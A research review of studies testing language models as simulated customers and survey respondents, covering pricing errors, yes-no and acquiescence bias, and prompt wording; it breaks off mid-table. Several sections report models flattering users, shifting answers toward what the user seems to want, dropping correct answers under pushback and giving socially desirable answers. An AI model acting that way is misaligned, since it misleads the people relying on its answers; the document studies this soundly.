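Brand, Israeli and Ngwe have become more cautious in describing their results. A February 2025 summary of their study, then called *Using GPT for Market Research* (2025), described "realistic results". The October 2025 abstract still described the estimates as "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the abstract revised in April 2026, the researchers write that the estimates are sometimes comparable to human ones but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed". They now recommend language models as a supplement to human studies, not a substitute.

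The October 2025 version already contained the evidence for the stricter wording, including the pancake toothpaste and MacBook examples. Readers who know the study only from its earlier abstracts probably have too favourable an impression of it.

Conjoint studies outside marketing have produced similar results. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published political science studies on subjects such as immigration and housing. They gave each simulated respondent one real participant's demographic details and the same choices that person had faced. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes predicted the direction of an effect correctly but predicted its size poorly, and results varied by model. Hung and colleagues regard this performance as an upper bound, since the original studies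 may have been in the models' training data.

### Chocolate, a glass bottle and earplugs

Brand and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with people who paid nothing. A study by Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger in the *Journal of Marketing Analytics* has a better benchmark. *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that each human participant named the highest price they would pay for one of four products. A randomly drawn price could then determine whether they bought it, which is the principle of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Oetzel and Maiberger then had OpenAI's GPT models simulate respondents with matching characteristics and value the same products.

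The simulated respondents' average willingness to pay was about 86 percent above the human average for a chocolate product, about 3 percent above it for a glass bottle, and below it for earplugs. The models also overstated willingness to pay for the fourth product. The researchers classed both that product and the chocolate as bought mainly for pleasure.

Hypothetical bias alone is unlikely to explain the error for chocolate. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis, people overstated their WTP for consumer products by 21 percent on average. If the chocolate buyers had overstated theirs by the same percentage in a survey, the model's average would still have been about 54 percent above their survey answers (1.86 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.54).

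The simulated and human averages for the glass bottle differed by only 3 percent, but the individual valuations were spread differently around them. Nordqvist reports that the two sets of answers therefore led to different pricing outcomes. A firm can't tell from the average alone how many people would buy at each price.

Some prompts mentioned a price range that the human participants never saw. Removing it changed the models' estimates substantially but did not consistently bring them closer to people's. The study also used different GPT versions for different products, so the larger error for chocolate could be due to either the product or the model.

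### Choosing between lives

A newer model, GPT-5.4, did fairly well in a study of choices with much larger stakes. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed people and the model pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story summarised a whole life in a few paragraphs, including the person's family, friends, job, household income and age at death.

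The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and varied the details. A character might die at 64 in one version and at 87 in another, and the income could be up to a third higher or lower than usual for the job. Some versions mentioned hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours. Varying the details let the researchers estimate, as in a conjoint study, how much income people would give up for a longer or easier life. The main sample of 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, made 29,748 choices. GPT-5.4 then made the same choices before the human results were public.

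Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a random person's choice better than another person's choices did, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.22. One reason is that GPT-5.4 was much more consistent than people, a quarter of whom changed their minds when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. Another is that the model tended to side with the majority, which is the best strategy for predicting a stranger's choice. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86 percent of pairs, or 92 percent if it could reason in writing first, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

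Predicting choices is easier than getting the trade-offs right. To compare the trade-offs, the researchers divided the coefficient of each feature by the coefficient of income. They report GPT-5.4's coefficients as multiples of the human ones: 1.84 for a longer life and 1.27 for income. GPT-5.4 therefore valued a longer life, in terms of income, at

1.84 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.45

times the human value. The same calculation for all four cases gives these differences:

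| Feature | GPT-5.4 answering at once | GPT-5.4 reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 45% above people | 127% above people |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 31% below people | 75% above people |

Abdel Haq and colleagues stress that the immediate answers were within 50 percent of the human values and that the differences were not statistically significant. The differences were not significant partly because the human values are imprecise, and an error of 45 percent would still matter to a government deciding how much to spend on road safety. GPT-3.5's values for laptop memory and storage were if anything slightly closer, at 10 to 36 percent below people's.

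The stories also differed in ways the researchers had not varied, such as the character's friendships and hobbies. GPT-5.4 and people largely agreed on how much each of the 28 basic stories was worth in income. When the model answered without reasoning first, its valuations rose one for one with people's, and the human valuations explained 84 percent of the variation in the model's. When it reasoned first, they explained 58 percent.

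Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating what they would trade for it. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most striking details of a story, whereas people may weigh income against years of life by intuition.

They also tried giving GPT-5.4 information about the person whose choice it was predicting, first basic facts such as age and number of children, and then answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work and risk. Neither helped much. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) predicted a different kind of valuation, how much money people would accept to give up digital services and other goods, and found that detailed personal information beyond demographics did significantly improve accuracy. The benefit may depend on the good, since accuracy also varied between goods.

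### Giving up pay for flexible work

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses a field experiment by Mas and Pallais, which gives evidence closer to real decisions than a survey does. People applying for work in a US call centre chose between two versions of the same job. One was a standard 40-hour week in the office, and the other usually offered some flexibility, such as working from home. The wages varied, so an applicant might have to choose between working from home for $16.50 an hour and working in the office for $19. The applicants' choices show how much pay they would give up for each arrangement.

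In November 2026 Saxena and colleagues reported how eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, made these choices. For each model and for the applicants, they drew a curve of the share who would take the flexible job at each difference in pay. Before drawing the applicants' curve, they corrected for the 25 to 30 percent of applicants who seemed to have chosen at random. They then measured the area between each model's curve and the applicants' curve, which gives a distance in dollars per hour.

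GPT-6 Sol came closest among the language models, with an average distance of $1.55 an hour across five working arrangements. The average distance was about $1.66 for Claude Haiku 5.5, about $1.83 for Gemini 4 Argon and about $2.15 for GPT-6 Luna.

These distances are only a rough upper limit on the error in average WTP. Suppose half the applicants would give up nothing to work from home and the other half would give up $4 an hour. A model that would always give up $2 has the right average, but its distance from the applicants is $2. GPT-6 Sol's average could therefore be almost exactly right or off by as much as $1.55.

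The models resembled the one in this example. As the pay cut grew, applicants gradually switched to the standard job, while most language models took the flexible job up to a certain pay cut and almost never beyond it. Saxena and colleagues also tested a newer kind of program, the decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The four leading decision models all came closer to the applicants than any language model did, and the best had a distance of $1.14.

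Mas and Pallais published their experiment in 2017, so all these models may have been trained on text about it. The life-stories study does not have this weakness.

### Whether the errors have a direction

In the results so far, simulated customers don't always overstate WTP by about the same percentage, so a firm can't correct their answers by dividing them all by the same number.

| What was valued | Model | Simulated value ÷ human value |
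|---|---|---|
| Fluoride, pilot | text-davinci-003 | 1.04 |
| Deodorant without aluminium | text-davinci-003 | 0.46 |
| Fluoride, first main study | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.15 |
| Laptop memory and storage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Projector in a laptop | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 3 |
| Tablet memory, storage and screen size | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.70 to 4.12 |
| Chocolate | GPT models | 1.86 |
| Glass bottle | GPT models | 1.03 |
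| Earplugs | GPT models | below 1 |
| Longer life | GPT-5.4, answering at once | 1.45 |
| Avoiding hardship at work | GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.69 |

Overestimates are more common in this table, and some are very large. But ratios exaggerate the difference, because they can be any number above 1 for overestimates and only between 0 and 1 for underestimates. Every study in the table also produced at least one underestimate. Dividing all the GPT models' answers by 1.86 would correct the estimate for the chocolate but leave the one for the glass bottle about 45 percent too low. Division also can't correct estimates with the wrong sign, which the table leaves out.

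Whether models overvalue or undervalue a product might depend on its type, as the split between pleasurable and practical products in Oetzel and Maiberger's study suggests. But GPT-3.5 overvalued fluoride threefold, even though it is practical. Novelty might explain some of the other cases. GPT-3.5 overvalued all three features that Brand and colleagues introduced as new, and novelty sometimes appeared as the reason in its replies. This may be specific to GPT-3.5, though, since GPT-4o valued the projector about as people did.

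Models may also be repeating shop prices. When Brand and colleagues asked a model for the highest price a customer would pay for a Surface laptop, the median answer was $1,000, close to the laptop's market price. A model that repeated shop prices would overstate average WTP for products that most people consider overpriced, and understate it for products that most people would happily pay more for. This single cause would therefore produce errors in different directions for different products. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

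### Older and newer models

Early models made some errors that later ones did not. In a 2024 study by Goli and Singh, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. GPT-3.5 chose the earlier payment however much larger the later one was. GPT-4 weighed the amount against the delay, but still discounted later payments considerably more than people do.

Newer models have not always matched people more closely. On the same toothpaste survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people less closely than the older text-davinci-003 did, but GPT-4o greatly improved on GPT-3.5's estimate for the projector. Brand and colleagues repeated their first laptop study with several other models from 2024. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overvalued the MacBook by far more than the GPT models did, and the smallest Llama 3 model undervalued most features. A firm that chose its model by general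 reputation could easily have got worse estimates than GPT-3.5's.

In the life-stories study, a model's size mattered more than its release date. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o3, both released in 2025, gave results broadly similar to GPT-5.4's, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Among the late-2026 models that Saxena and colleagues tested on job choices, GPT-6 Sol did better than the smaller GPT-6 Luna. However, Google's free Gemma 4 came slightly closer to the applicants' choices than Gemini 4 Argon did.

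Greater capability may not remove these errors by itself, because developers train models to reason well, and people often don't reason well when they shop or choose a job. Saxena and colleagues note that leading models often become "hyper-rational" in economic tests and so less like people. GPT-5.4's valuations of longer life and easier work were further from people's when it was allowed to reason. A new model may be better or worse than the last one at imitating customers, so a firm that switches models has to repeat the comparison with human answers.

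## Agreeableness, sycophancy and simulated customers who rarely refuse

A language model simulating a customer can answer yes too often for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Excessive agreeableness is a common explanation when simulated customers offer too much. The table shows how each of the four reasons could affect the answer to "Would you give $20 to this charity?"

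| Tendency | Effect on the answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Default agreeableness: accepting, approving or giving when nothing in the prompt pushes the model to | Yes for many people who would decline | Remove every hint of what the user wants, then compare the answers with what people do |
| Sycophancy: shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want | More yeses when the user mentions that she runs the charity | Remove the user's stake, or reverse it |
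| Acquiescence: answering yes more often than the content of the question warrants | Yes to giving the $20 and also yes to keeping it | Reverse the question |
| Social desirability bias: giving the answer that makes the respondent look good | Yes to giving and no to keeping | Ask what a third person would do |

The same tendencies can raise or lower simulated purchases. Social desirability bias might raise the price a model would pay for fair-trade coffee and lower the price it would pay for cigarettes. A sycophantic model would offer less to a user who calls the product overpriced. A model may also favour whichever answer comes first or last. This can be mistaken for any of the four tendencies until the researcher swaps the order of the answers.

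Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured it as agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's actions in a personal conflict, supporting their politics, or failing to question how they described a situation. None of these directly measures how a model answers a question about money.

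### Reversing the question

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model says yes 90 percent of the time to "Would you donate this $20?" and 60 percent of the time to "Would you keep this $20?" Nobody can do both, so the two shares should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 150. If *d* is the share that would donate without any bias, and the pull towards yes adds the same amount *b* to both answers, then

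- 0.90 = *d* + *b*
- 0.60 = (1 − *d*) + *b*

Adding the two equations gives 1.50 = 1 + 2*b*, so the pull is 25 points and the corrected share of donors is 65 percent.

The result depends on the pull being equal. If the pull instead turns half of all noes into yeses, the corrected share is 80 percent, because 80 plus half of 20 is 90, and 20 plus half of 80 is 60. Both assumptions fit the two answers perfectly, so a researcher who has only those answers can't choose between them. The two questions also have to be true opposites, because someone who would give $10 and keep $10 could reasonably say yes to both.

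Reversing the question doesn't reveal social desirability bias. If a wish to look good adds 15 points to donating and takes 15 points from keeping, the total stays the same, and the corrected 65 percent is still 15 points too high.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that acquiescence in people amounts to about 10 percent. Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on questions about legal texts. Each question came in several forms: a neutral choice between two options, a yes-or-no question about the first option, and questions asking whether the model agreed or disagreed with it. In English, all five models accepted the first option less often when they had to answer yes or no. GPT-4o accepted it 37 percent of the time, down from 63 percent with the neutral choice. Braun concludes that models,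 unlike people, lean towards answering "no", regardless of whether it indicates agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's counts for the reversed questions, however, suggest that four of the five models lean towards yes. A consistent model's yeses to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" should add up to 100 percent. In the English data they add up to 98 percent for GPT-4o and to between 120 and 130 percent for the other four models. If both questions pull equally towards yes, the lean in those four is 10 to 15 points, about as large as in people. Braun compared the noes to "Do you disagree?" with how often the model had rejected the option in the neutral question, although a "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the option. He also used only one wording for each form, and his questions were about legal clauses, which are very different from consumer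 products such as coffee makers.

### A lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas

Another study found that models leaned towards "no" when judging what someone should do. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes how Vanessa Cheung and colleagues at University College London gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. They asked about an action and then about its opposite, such as leaving a meeting to help a roommate and staying in the meeting. The gap between yes and no averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the models. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning a model to behave well introduces or amplifies this bias.

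The same study found that the models strongly favoured inaction when it was the altruistic option. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. If this carries over to donations, a simulated donor would almost never cancel a monthly gift but would be much less reliable about starting one, and a charity using the model to predict cancellations would underestimate them.

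Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, argues that a model's "no" to a question such as "Do you approve?" may reflect a bias towards the word "no" or towards the answer printed last, rather than disapproval. To separate these explanations, Huang reversed the question, swapped the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

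Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible bias towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and the order for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting things, so its apparent moral caution came almost entirely from the format.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. Reversing the question gave an apparent bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels the model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, possibly because a bias against the word "yes" had offset a bias towards agreeing in the first test. The ordinary reversed-question test misses this kind of acquiescence. Huang tested newer models than Cheung's team did, so the results can't establish what caused the bias in the older ones, but they do show that "models say no" isn't a general rule.

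As with the investment portfolios described earlier, these biases were largest where the model was nearly undecided, which makes them a particular problem for measuring willingness to pay (WTP). They almost disappeared where the model strongly favoured one side. Huang models this pattern with a logistic curve, which flattens out near 0 and 100 percent. The same kind of curve gives a corrected share of 71 percent in the invented charity example, between the 65 and 80 percent from the simpler assumptions.

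### Customers who don't walk away

The strongest evidence that simulated customers refuse too rarely comes from Chen's matchmaking conversations, described earlier, because Chen knew which customers had paid. The customers were Chinese parents seeking a match for an adult child, and the salesperson was a language model. In the main test, a Claude model wrote the parent's next message at up to three points in each of 374 conversations. The table shows how many of the real and simulated messages fell into two of Chen's five stages of interest.

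| Share of messages | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The model overstated interest by 0.40 points for non-buyers but only 0.09 for buyers. It expressed interest where real customers had refused. When one real parent wrote "Busy", for example, the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The model didn't overstate purchases, as decisions to buy appeared in 4.3 percent of non-buyers' messages, both real and simulated. The result was about the same when a DeepSeek model played the customer, and the gap between non-buyers and buyers grew slightly when a DeepSeek model did the sorting.

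Chen then tried to fix this by telling the simulated customer that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. In 200 conversations, this reduced the error for non-buyers from 0.40 to 0.10. But simulated buyers, who had been slightly too interested, were now not interested enough, by 0.19 points. The difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that a prompt can make a model act uninterested but can't make it identify which customers should be uninterested.

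This conclusion somewhat overstates the model's error, because some difference between the groups would remain even with a perfect simulation. Two parents could have identical conversations until one writes "Busy" and never pays, while the other asks the price and then pays. A simulator that wrote each reply half the time would have the right mix, but it would seem too keen for the parent who leaves and not keen enough for the parent who pays. The table fits this account, since simulated non-buyers and buyers resisted at almost the same rate.

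The average over all customers does reveal a fault. About 28 percent of the customers in Chen's data paid. With that mix, the original simulator overstated interest by about 0.31 points, and the one given permission to lose interest overstated it by about 0.02. One added instruction may therefore usefully improve a firm's estimate of overall interest, but it won't help the firm predict which customers will leave.

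The simulated customers' extra interest also depended on what the salesperson had just done. After a sales pitch, 45 percent of real customers and 75 percent of simulated ones were considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5 and 4.7 percent. A model that was agreeable by default should have produced overly interested customers in both situations. This pattern looks more like sycophancy towards the seller, although Chen did not vary the pitches at random. Either way, a company that tests its sales agent on simulated customers will overestimate how well pressure works.

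The single-author study covers one service in one country, where Chen says parents often refuse indirectly. Nobody checked the models' sorting of messages against human judgement. Chen also tested only single replies. A simulated customer who is slightly too polite in each message could drift much further over a whole conversation.

### Answers that look good

People can usually infer more about someone's character from a donation than from a purchase. The best-known evidence of social desirability bias in language models comes from personality questionnaires. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Aadesh Salecha and Johannes Eichstaedt discuss their study of various models' answers to a 100-question survey of five personality traits. They asked the questions one at a time in separate conversations, in batches, and all at once.

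The more questions a model saw together, the more socially desirable its answers became: more outgoing, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic. The shift began after about five questions, or immediately if the researchers told the model that it was taking a personality test. Salecha compares it to meeting an average person who, five questions later, is in the 90th percentile for extroversion. Eichstaedt says that effects this large never occur in people.

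Acquiescence is unlikely to explain most of this. Salecha and Eichstaedt also worded questions so that a high score was bad, which should have removed the shift if the models had just been saying yes. The shift shrank only a little. Shuffling and paraphrasing the questions made no difference.

The study measured personality, not money, so the size of the effect on donations is unknown. Its results are still a reason to ask a simulated donor each question in a new conversation, since a series of questions about kindness could reveal what the survey is about, though a single question about a charity may be enough to reveal it.

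Survey researchers often ask people what others would do, because the answer doesn't reflect on the person giving it. This seems to work less well on models. In Ma's dictator games, described earlier, models did not consistently improve when they predicted someone else's gift instead of choosing their own. A model may be too optimistic about people in general, not only about the person it is playing.

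### Agreeing with the user

Researchers isolate sycophancy by changing only what the user appears to want. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* with 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. In every prompt, they gave the model both people's full accounts and asked it to choose a side. They swapped only the labels showing which account was the user's, and balanced the order.

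Labelling an account as the user's raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with it by 9.3 on average. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so this shift is roughly enough to turn a 1 percent chance into a 99 percent chance. The shift was 16.1 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, so an average can hide errors in both directions. A firm could run the same test by describing a product as the user's own in one prompt and as a competitor's in another.

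Newer models differ greatly in which kinds of user pushback change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven models judge 240 short moral stories. They then replayed each conversation with and without one added line from the user. In some replays the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and in others the user mildly questioned the answer without giving an opinion. The table shows how much each line raised the share of changed answers in four of the models.

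| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten of the models, rankings by how much users' opinions swayed them and by how much challenges did were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A company that chose Sonnet 4.6 because it resists users' opinions could still find that asking "Are you sure she would buy it?" changes its forecasts. As with yes-no bias, the effect was largest on close calls. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where a model's earlier answers had been divided than where they had all agreed.

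Sycophancy can also change acquiescence. Without pressure from the user, the models' lean towards yes or no was at most 6.6 points on the moral stories. When pressure changed this lean, it usually moved it towards "no", in one case by 26 points. If the correction from the charity example is measured in a neutral conversation, it therefore can't be applied to one in which the user has expressed a view.

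An experiment with real donations shows why default generosity and sycophancy need separate tests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026), people who had entered a lottery for a £97 prize decided how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

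The model affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of its conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, according to another language model that classified the conversations. Hardly any adviser of either kind openly challenged the person. Participants found the model more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the advice made no statistically significant difference to how much they donated. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

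When Maier and colleagues gave the decision to the model with no participant in the conversation, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the live conversations, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers think the model adapted to the people it was talking to. If so, sycophancy moved its suggestions away from its default of giving everything and towards whatever the user already had in mind. The researchers did not assign people's opening positions at random, so something else about a live conversation could also have lowered the figure.

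For someone simulating donors, £97 is the more worrying result because, as a forecast, it is more than three times what people without advice chose to give. Making the model less sycophantic would not correct this overestimate, because the model had no user to please.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, in which developers train a model on people's choices between alternative replies. This explanation is plausible because raters often prefer replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested it in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), using three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons correct answers, repeats users' opinions and flatters them when giving advice.

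Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent as high as afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It might still be an indirect cause of sycophancy, because other language models that had been through preference training had written many of the example answers. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the models most companies use.

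Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two behaviours that may have different origins. They tested 13 model versions from five lines of development. Every model trained only on text already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from those models and appeared after later training.

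Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, disagree about the second behaviour. They followed 741 versions of models from 30 lines and found that both kinds of yielding usually appear before the final stages of training. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers began mixing instructions into the training text. The conflict may be partly due to method, because Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, and a model may more easily give up an answer it would not have chosen.

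Huang and Cai also found that later training largely determines which questions a model yields on, even if the model already yielded often before that training. For one 8-billion-parameter model, using the version from its own preference training to predict where the finished model would yield removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while using a different model built from the same starting point removed only 19 percent. Two models with the same average sycophancy may therefore yield on different products, and a test of one is a poor guide to the other even if they share a base.

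### Remedies

Telling a model not to be biased is the easiest remedy and one of the least reliable. In Christian and Mazor's tests with disputes, telling the models not to be sycophantic made GPT-4.1 side against the user on average, while Qwen still sided strongly with the user. In decisions such as loans and promotions, telling the models to ignore an applicant's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave when that information was left out. Both models also became more likely to say yes, so an instruction meant to remove one bias can add acquiescence.

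Hiding which person is the user works better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer from a second copy of itself, which had read the same dispute with neutral names such as "Person D" and "Person Q" in place of "me" and "them". This greatly reduced sycophancy but did not remove it, because the models accepted the copy's answer more often when it favoured the user. A researcher can avoid this bias by using the copy's answer directly, but she would have to write the neutral version herself, because the models seldom consulted a copy unprompted and often left out necessary details when they did.

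This method suits market research because the prompt doesn't need to mention who makes the product or hopes to sell it. It can't be applied to the simulated customer's own characteristics, because the firm wants the answer to depend on her age and income. It also doesn't affect default agreeableness, so a copy that doesn't know who is asking may still give the whole £97 to charity.

It is harder to hide information from purchasing agents, because they need to know what their users like. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Writer, tested models on factual questions about company finances. GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 87 percent when the user openly contradicted it, but fell to 49 percent when the prompt instead included invented information about the user's beliefs and habits that conflicted with the correct answer. Accuracy rose to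 67 percent when another model first filtered out that information. A shopping agent should let a user's love of a brand influence what it buys, but not what it reports about the brand's price or quality, so a filter would have to distinguish between these two uses.

Reasoning before answering usually makes models less sycophantic. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggested wrong answers to six older models. On questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-3.5 switched to the user's suggestion 32 percent of the time without reasoning and 24 percent with it. Reasoning lowered the rate from 5 to 1 percent for o3-mini but raised it from 8 to 17 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were more easily swayed on questions without a correct answer, which include most questions about what someone would pay. When a model gave in after reasoning,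 it sometimes supported the user's view with faulty arithmetic or a one-sided argument, so a careful explanation doesn't prove that the model answered independently.

A simpler remedy for yes-no bias is to avoid asking for a yes or a no. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Of about 23,000 replies, 97.5 percent contained a clear decision, and the two classifiers never disagreed about which course of action a model had chosen. The decisions also agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales. Free-form answers remove the effects of particular words and their order, but not a general reluctance to refuse. Chen's simulated parents, for example, also answered in their own words, and they asked about the price instead of saying they were busy.

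## How the wording of the prompt changes the answer

A simulated customer can also give a poor answer because the model interprets the question differently from the researcher who wrote it. For example, "This mug costs $12. Would you buy it?" leaves out the kind of shop, the mug's usual price and the price of other mugs, so the model has to fill in these details. Wording and layout can change the answer too, even when they add no information.

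### Forty groceries at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested a basic market research task, estimating what share of people would buy a product at each price. They used 40 popular products from Walmart's website, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, that it was a customer in a grocery store, named a product and its price, and asked whether it would purchase the product. They collected 50 answers for each product at each price.

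They also surveyed 1,000 Americans, 991 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person answered one question about every product, at a price drawn at random. This gave about 90 human answers for each product at each price.

The share of people who would buy fell as the price rose, but the share of the model's simulated customers who would buy rose at first and then fell. Chance can't explain the initial rise, because each point on the model's average curve combines 2,000 answers and has a standard error of about one percentage point. The curve had the same shape when the researchers left out the price of zero.

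In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the test with the larger GPT-4o and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The model produced the same kind of curve. It reasoned that a price of zero might be a mistake and declined the product.

### What the model infers from a price

Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini fill in blanks about the rest of the scene to find out what else changed with a product's price. When they raised the price, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. The imagined shop selling a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $3.30 therefore had cheaper alternatives and stock closer to expiring than the one selling it at $16.52.

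These inferences are reasonable, because prices in real shops do carry this kind of information. In an experiment with people, though, a randomly drawn price can't change what a participant paid last month. A simulated participant has no purchase history except what the model infers from the prompt, which includes the price.

### Seeing a price and setting a price

Gui and Toubia call a prompt ambiguous if it could stand for two questions with different correct answers. "The product is priced at $12. Do you purchase it?" could mean either of these:

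- How often do people buy this product when they happen to find it at $12?
- How often would people buy it if someone set the price to $12 and changed nothing else?

If *D* is the price and *Y* is a purchase, the answer to the first question is *P*(*Y* | *D*), the probability of a purchase given the price. The answer to the second is *P*(*Y* | do(*D*)). The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone has set the price from outside, so the price carries no information about anything else.

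An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A shop charges $9 for a travel mug for most of the year and $12 in December, when people are looking for gifts. Half of the year's visitors come in December.

| | At $9 | At $12 |
|---|---|---|
| December visitors who would buy | 40% | 30% |
| Other visitors who would buy | 20% | 10% |
| Visitors who buy, according to the shop's records | 20% | 30% |
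| Visitors who would buy if the shop drew prices at random all year | 30% | 20% |

In the shop's records, the mug appears to sell better at $12, because the shop charged $12 only when demand was high. If the shop set the price at random, December visitors would be split evenly between the two prices, and the results would show that the higher price reduces sales. A firm choosing a price needs to know this effect, but a model trained mostly on text about ordinary prices and purchases may give an answer closer to the pattern in the records.

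For a straight-line relationship, the slope that someone would read from the records is

*b* = *β* + Cov(*U*, *D*) / Var(*D*),

where *β* is the true effect of price and *U* stands for everything else that affects purchases. The second term is zero if the price is random. In the mug example, the $3 increase has a true effect of −10 percentage points, the season adds 20, and the records show +10.

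An ambiguous prompt can make simulated customers look too sensitive to price as well as not sensitive enough. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) uses simulated supermarket data in which shops offer their deepest discounts in weeks when demand is already high. A model that learns this pattern forecasts sales well but overstates the effect of price, because it credits the discounts with purchases that people would have made anyway.

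Gui and Toubia prove that no model can answer both versions of an ambiguous question correctly, because the prompt is the same for both. The proof doesn't show which version a model will answer. A future model that always assumed someone had set the price would do well in every pricing study and fail only on questions market researchers rarely ask. The inverted curve is better evidence of a practical problem, at least for the models that produced it.

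### Why adding detail can backfire

Gui and Toubia tried to fill in the missing information by creating 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household size. The personas improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it.

The next prompt also stated the price of a competing drink, fixed at $8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola. The simulated customers now bought the Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. The model no longer had to guess the competitor's price, but its answers now depended only on how the two prices compared. Psychologists call such excessive attention to whatever a question mentions focalism. Real shoppers often don't check what the next brand costs, and some prefer Coca-Cola enough to pay extra for it.

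In another test, the researchers used a panel of people who had answered the same pricing questions and many others about their personality and finances. They added these details to the prompt step by step and measured the average gap between the simulated and human shares of buyers.

| Details in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic details | 0.225 |
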